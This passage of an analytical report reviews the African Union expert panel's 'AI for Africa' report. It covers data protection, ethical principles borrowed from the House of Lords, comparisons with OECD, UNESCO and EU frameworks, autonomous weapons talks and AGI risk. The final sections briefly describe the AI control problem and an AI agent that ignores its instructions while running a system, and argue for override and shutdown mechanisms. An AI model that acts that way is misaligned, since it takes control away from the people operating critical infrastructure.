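National data protection laws have advanced further than the treaty. By early 2025, about 40 of the AU's 55 members had such a law, and somewhat fewer had a working regulator. Years can pass between adopting a law and enforcing it. South Africa passed its Protection of Personal Information Act in 2013, but most of it took effect only in July 2020, and organisations then had another year to comply.

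A working regulator can act against a foreign company. Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, scanned the irises of many Kenyans and paid them in digital tokens. In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ruled that the project had not properly assessed the risks to people's data and had used the payments to induce consent. It ordered Worldcoin to delete the scans under the supervision of Kenya's data protection commissioner.

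## What ethical principles does the report set, and how do they compare with global frameworks?

Data protection is one part of a wider ethics of AI. APET gives five guiding principles for policy in chapter 5 and discusses problems such as bias, responsibility and gender in chapter 7.

### Five guiding principles

The first principle is that scientific knowledge should accompany technology. The panel distinguishes conceptual knowledge of AI, which is the same everywhere, from contextual knowledge, which depends on local culture and economics. For example, if Malawi buys a crop-disease app trained on photographs from Brazilian farms, a ministry may notice that it fails on Malawian maize. With its own trained engineers, the ministry could also find out why and retrain the app on local photographs.

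The second principle, African solutions to African problems, warns against always looking elsewhere for ready-made answers. The panel uses Europe as its model. In a 2018 declaration on AI, European governments promised a legal and ethical framework built on EU rights and values, which the panel reads as a European solution to a European problem. The example shows a region building on its own values, but it is weaker evidence that those values differ from Africa's, because the panel quotes privacy, transparency and accountability, and the AU's own Malabo Convention also protects privacy. The panel also credits the declaration to the European Commission, although national governments signed it, and cites it as "België, 2018", using the Dutch name for Belgium as the author's surname.

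Under the third principle, awareness of diversity, governments should treat Africa's many peoples and languages as an advantage to manage and use. The federated strategy follows from this principle.

The fourth principle is the social management of AI. The panel sees AI as a social process with side effects, and wants governments to manage the technology's risks, creators and future. It says AI is not value-free, because its creators' values shape it, but this conflicts with its claim that only human use makes AI "evil or virtuous". The first claim is the better one, because a hiring program that has learned to prefer men will discriminate even if the manager uses it as intended. That justifies rules for developers as well as users. The panel presents the principle as part of the African heritage, but its name probably comes from the United States. The bibliography lists an essay by Edward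 Wenk, an American engineer who was a professor of "social management of technology" at the University of Washington.

The fifth principle, AI for the good of all, puts people at the centre of AI policy. It contains the report's most concrete ethical text, and the majority of that text comes from London.

### Borrowing from the House of Lords

APET takes three principles almost word for word from *AI in the UK* (2018), in which the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence proposed five principles for an AI code. Under the first two, AI should serve "the common good and benefit of humanity" and operate on "principles of intelligibility and fairness" (UK Parliament, *UK can lead the way on ethical AI says Lords Committee*). The third protects the data rights and privacy of individuals, families and communities.

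The panel changed the other two principles. The Lords wrote that all citizens should have the right to be educated so that they can flourish alongside AI. In the panel's version, AI should "be open for all citizens to be educated", which drops the right and barely makes sense. The Lords' last principle is that AI should never have "autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive" people, as quoted in Kelly's *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Crucial says House of Lords*. The panel keeps this principle and adds that the decisions of AI's creators should be subject to transparency, liability, accountability, justification and redress. This is an improvement, because none of the Lords' five principles mentions liability or redress.

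The report rejects "copy-and-paste" policy from the North but takes its ethics from a British House of Lords committee. The panel can fairly defend this. It says it is drawing "inspiration" from the Lords, its second principle allows Africa to borrow ideas if it adapts them to African realities, and rules such as not deceiving people aren't specific to Britain. But the panel falls short of its own standard, because neither of its two changes to the Lords' principles has anything to do with Africa. It could have required AI systems to work in the languages their users speak, or companies to get a community's consent before training a model on its traditional knowledge.

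### Bias, blame and African values

Chapter 7 is most useful on bias, especially what it calls discrimination by proxy. A lender's model may treat ethnic groups differently even without data on ethnicity, because it uses applicants' home districts, which in a divided city reveal much the same information. Deleting ethnicity from the data does not solve this, and it makes the problem harder to find, because testers need to know who belongs to which group. The panel's own examples are speech software that fails to recognise women's voices and facial recognition that fails on black women's faces. The panel proposes an agreement between government and industry on transparency and fairness, but this would do little about companies that refused to sign.

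The advice on robots is more detailed. For care, companion and nanny robots, the panel wants policy to define "care" and "companionship", state the robots' limits and guide how people behave towards them. This is an odd priority, since chapter 6 shows that hardly any African AI start-ups work on robotics.

The panel also raises the responsibility gap, in which an AI system causes harm but nobody seems to be to blame. Suppose a clinic's software wrongly sends a patient home and she dies. The nurse followed the software, the clinic bought an approved product, and the developer could not have predicted the error. APET asks whether responsibility lies with manufacturers, programmers, users or the software itself, and leaves the question open. It suggests that artificial agents cannot yet have full moral status but need some "functional morality". This is reasonable as philosophy but would be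 a poor basis for law, because software cannot pay compensation and a company could blame the software to excuse itself. A law can close the gap without settling the software's moral status, by making the developer or the clinic pay whether or not it was at fault. Many countries already treat makers of defective products this way.

The panel says AI used in courts must respect human rights, avoid discrimination, be fair and explainable, and use good data and secure systems. These requirements match four of the five principles in the Council of Europe's 2018 ethical charter on AI in judicial systems. The report lists the charter in its bibliography but does not credit it in this passage. The panel leaves out the fifth principle, user control, which allows a judge to depart from the software's recommendation and entitles the people in a case to know whether the court used AI. A defendant whose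 bail depends on a prediction probably needs this protection more than any of the others.

The panel discusses women both as builders of AI and as people affected by it. According to the panel, women hold fewer than 22% of jobs in AI-related fields worldwide, and the gap is wider among researchers from French-speaking countries. It expects automation to threaten clerical and bank-teller jobs, which women mostly hold. It also objects that digital assistants with women's voices present women as suited to secondary roles, though one of its examples, Eliza, was a 1960s text program with no voice. The panel wants support for women researchers and "substantial percentages" of women and girls in every AI initiative, but these remedies are vague and it gives no figure.

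In Chapter 7, the panel also asks how Africans can ensure that the values built into artificial agents are their own "and not just" those of Western ethical systems, but the chapter names no African ethical tradition that might supply them. The African Union's Continental AI Strategy names Ubuntu, which it describes as respect for the community over individuality. In genetic research, for example, a researcher guided by Ubuntu might ask the donor's family or community for consent as well as the donor, because one person's DNA reveals a good deal about her relatives. But if community consent replaced the donor's, village elders could give away her medical data against her will. Requiring both is safer, and the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights supports this approach because it protects individuals as well as peoples. The panel's principle of diversity is also a reason not to assume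 that Africans share a single set of values.

### Comparison with the OECD, UNESCO and the EU

APET summarises the OECD's AI principles of 2019 but makes two mistakes. It gives the first principle as "AI should benefit people", but the OECD's version also includes the planet. It also says that six South American countries signed alongside the OECD's members, although the six included Romania and Costa Rica. The OECD revised the principles in 2024, giving more weight to protecting the environment, addressing false information and being able to shut down harmful systems.

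UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI has a stronger claim to represent Africa, because UNESCO's member states, which include almost every African country, adopted it unanimously in November 2021. The EU AI Act is the only binding law of the three. Its bans on practices such as social scoring have applied since February 2025, and the European Commission announced that a ban on apps that make fake nude images began to apply in December 2026. The main duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

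| | APET | OECD, revised 2024 | UNESCO, 2021 | EU AI Act, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights | Human rights, privacy, fairness | Human rights, rule of law, democratic values | Human rights and dignity as the foundation | Some uses banned; rights assessments for some high-risk uses to come |
| Transparency | Intelligible systems | Information that lets people challenge a result | Explanations suited to the context | Disclosure rules for chatbots and deepfakes |
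| Accountability | Liability and redress, but no answer on who is liable | Each party answers for its own role | Always a person or legal entity | Legal duties for providers and users |
| Safety | Security and group-by-group testing | Means to override or shut down harmful systems | Human control over life-and-death decisions | Risk management and human oversight to come |
| Environment | A passing mention | Environmental sustainability | Assessment of impact over a system's life | Energy records for general-purpose models; other measures mostly voluntary |
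| Culture and diversity | Two of the five principles | Diversity and non-discrimination | A policy area of its own | Checks for bias, little on culture |
| Enforcement | None | None | None | Fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover |

The panel's principles are closest to the OECD's on rights and transparency, and they give culture more prominence than the OECD's or the EU's do. They are weakest on the environment, which matters in Africa because a data centre there may compete with households for electricity and water.

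Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, who helped draft the panel's report, also led the 24 experts who wrote the first draft of UNESCO's Recommendation. Chapter 7's questions about moral agency are close to her academic field, although the report does not say who wrote which chapter. Her work on both documents may explain some of their shared concerns, but it does not make the report an early version of the Recommendation. Much of the panel's text already existed when UNESCO appointed its experts in March 2020, and governments later negotiated the Recommendation's final wording.

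The Continental AI Strategy is much closer to the global frameworks, partly because UNESCO helped with it. The African Union bases its principles on the African Charter and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The strategy lists carbon emissions, cooling water for data centres and electronic waste among AI's risks, but its governance measures set no limits on them. It recommends UNESCO's ethical impact assessment, a regional ethics board to review large AI research projects, and public registers that list the AI systems in use, the people they may affect, any incidents and how to complain. A register would help people such as refused loan applicants, who can't challenge a system if they don't know it exists.

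### Autonomous weapons

APET tells African countries to join "the ban" on offensive autonomous weapons, but no such ban existed in 2021 or in December 2026. The panel apparently meant the campaign for one, since it cites UN meetings and a 2017 open letter. The phrase comes from a 2015 open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". The panel left out those last words, which do the most to define what the ban would cover. "Offensive" is a poor test on its own, because the same armed drone can guard a base or attack a village.

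The UN talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member countries decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. Support for a treaty had been growing. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that by September more than 70 states had accepted an expert group's draft as a basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, counts 98 states in favour of binding rules midway through the convention's review conference in November.

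The conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate legal rules on AI weapons. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how delegates weakened a proposal for a binding protocol by 2028 until it no longer mentioned prohibitions. Russia also rejected the word "negotiate", so delegates agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open. The talks will continue until 2028, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. Løvold favours a treaty and blames both Russia and the United States, but in this account of the final hours only Russia is still objecting.

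African governments took a position on autonomous weapons before the panel did. In 2018 the African Group at the UN talks called for a ban on autonomous weapons without human control. In 2021 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights asked for human control over AI to become a human rights principle, and in 2024 West African states meeting in Freetown called for a binding treaty. But the African Union admits that African countries have only a limited role in the international negotiations. It also describes a danger that a weapons ban would not remove. If an AI system wrongly predicted an attack, one country could mobilise, its neighbour could respond, and the first could take that response as confirmation of the prediction.

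In allAfrica's *Africa Cannot Afford to Delay Regulating Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Rahel Hassen of the Institute for Security Studies compares autonomous weapons with cluster munitions, which came from foreign manufacturers and did lasting harm to African civilians. The comparison also suggests a way to regulate autonomous weapons. When the UN talks on cluster munitions stalled, willing states negotiated a ban elsewhere and adopted it in 2008, with strong African support. Russia and the United States never joined and would probably stay out of a similar treaty on autonomous weapons, but the treaty could still stop its members from buying such weapons or letting others move them through their territory.

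### Doomsday and general intelligence

In chapter 2, APET calls scenarios in which AI is a "grave and imminent danger" to humanity "fictional". A few lines later it says that the technological singularity, the point at which AI improves beyond human control, may be "decades or centuries away". It adds that breakthroughs are notoriously hard to predict and that countries need policies urgently. In early 2020 it was defensible to say that the danger was not imminent, but this was not a good reason to set it aside, because governments that cannot predict a breakthrough cannot count on decades of warning.

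The panel summarises the debate about existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival. It lists Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and the computer scientist Stuart Russell among those concerned, along with scholars who want more research on the control problem, which is how to build a self-improving AI that stays friendly once it is more intelligent than people. It also includes critics who find belief in superintelligence almost religious, and the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared the worry to fearing overpopulation on Mars. The panel does not say which arguments are better. Much of the passage closely follows Wikipedia's article on AGI from that period, which the bibliography does not list. Ng's comparison is persuasive only while AGI is far away, because it relies on the danger being too distant to need planning.

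The panel also cites the 23 AI principles of the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, but gives only their three headings. The long-term section of the principles says that people should avoid strong assumptions about the limits of future AI, and calling the danger fictional comes close to making such an assumption. It also says that efforts to reduce catastrophic risks should match their expected impact, which is probability multiplied by harm, so even a small chance of an enormous disaster deserves serious work. Another principle would allow superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity, rather than one state or organisation. This is close to the panel's own "AI for the good of all", and it matters to African countries because they are unlikely to build the first such system.

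Expert forecasts of AGI have become much earlier since the panel wrote. "AI for Africa" cites polls from 2012 and 2013 in which the typical expert gave AGI an even chance of arriving by a date between 2040 and 2050. In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at about 65%. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. These forecasts come from a few people who follow AI closely, not a broad survey, and they use different definitions. Even so, governments can no longer safely plan on AGI being "decades or centuries" away.

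The African Union wants research on AI's long-term risks, an annual safety conference and a centre of excellence on safety and security. But it defines a safe and secure system mainly as one that intruders cannot enter and that does not leak data. That definition covers the theft of hospital records, but not an AI agent that has permission to run a system and then ignores its instructions. For such cases, the OECD's revised principles recommend having ways to override, repair or shut down a system that threatens harm. An African government buying AI for its electricity grid could put that requirement in the contract now.
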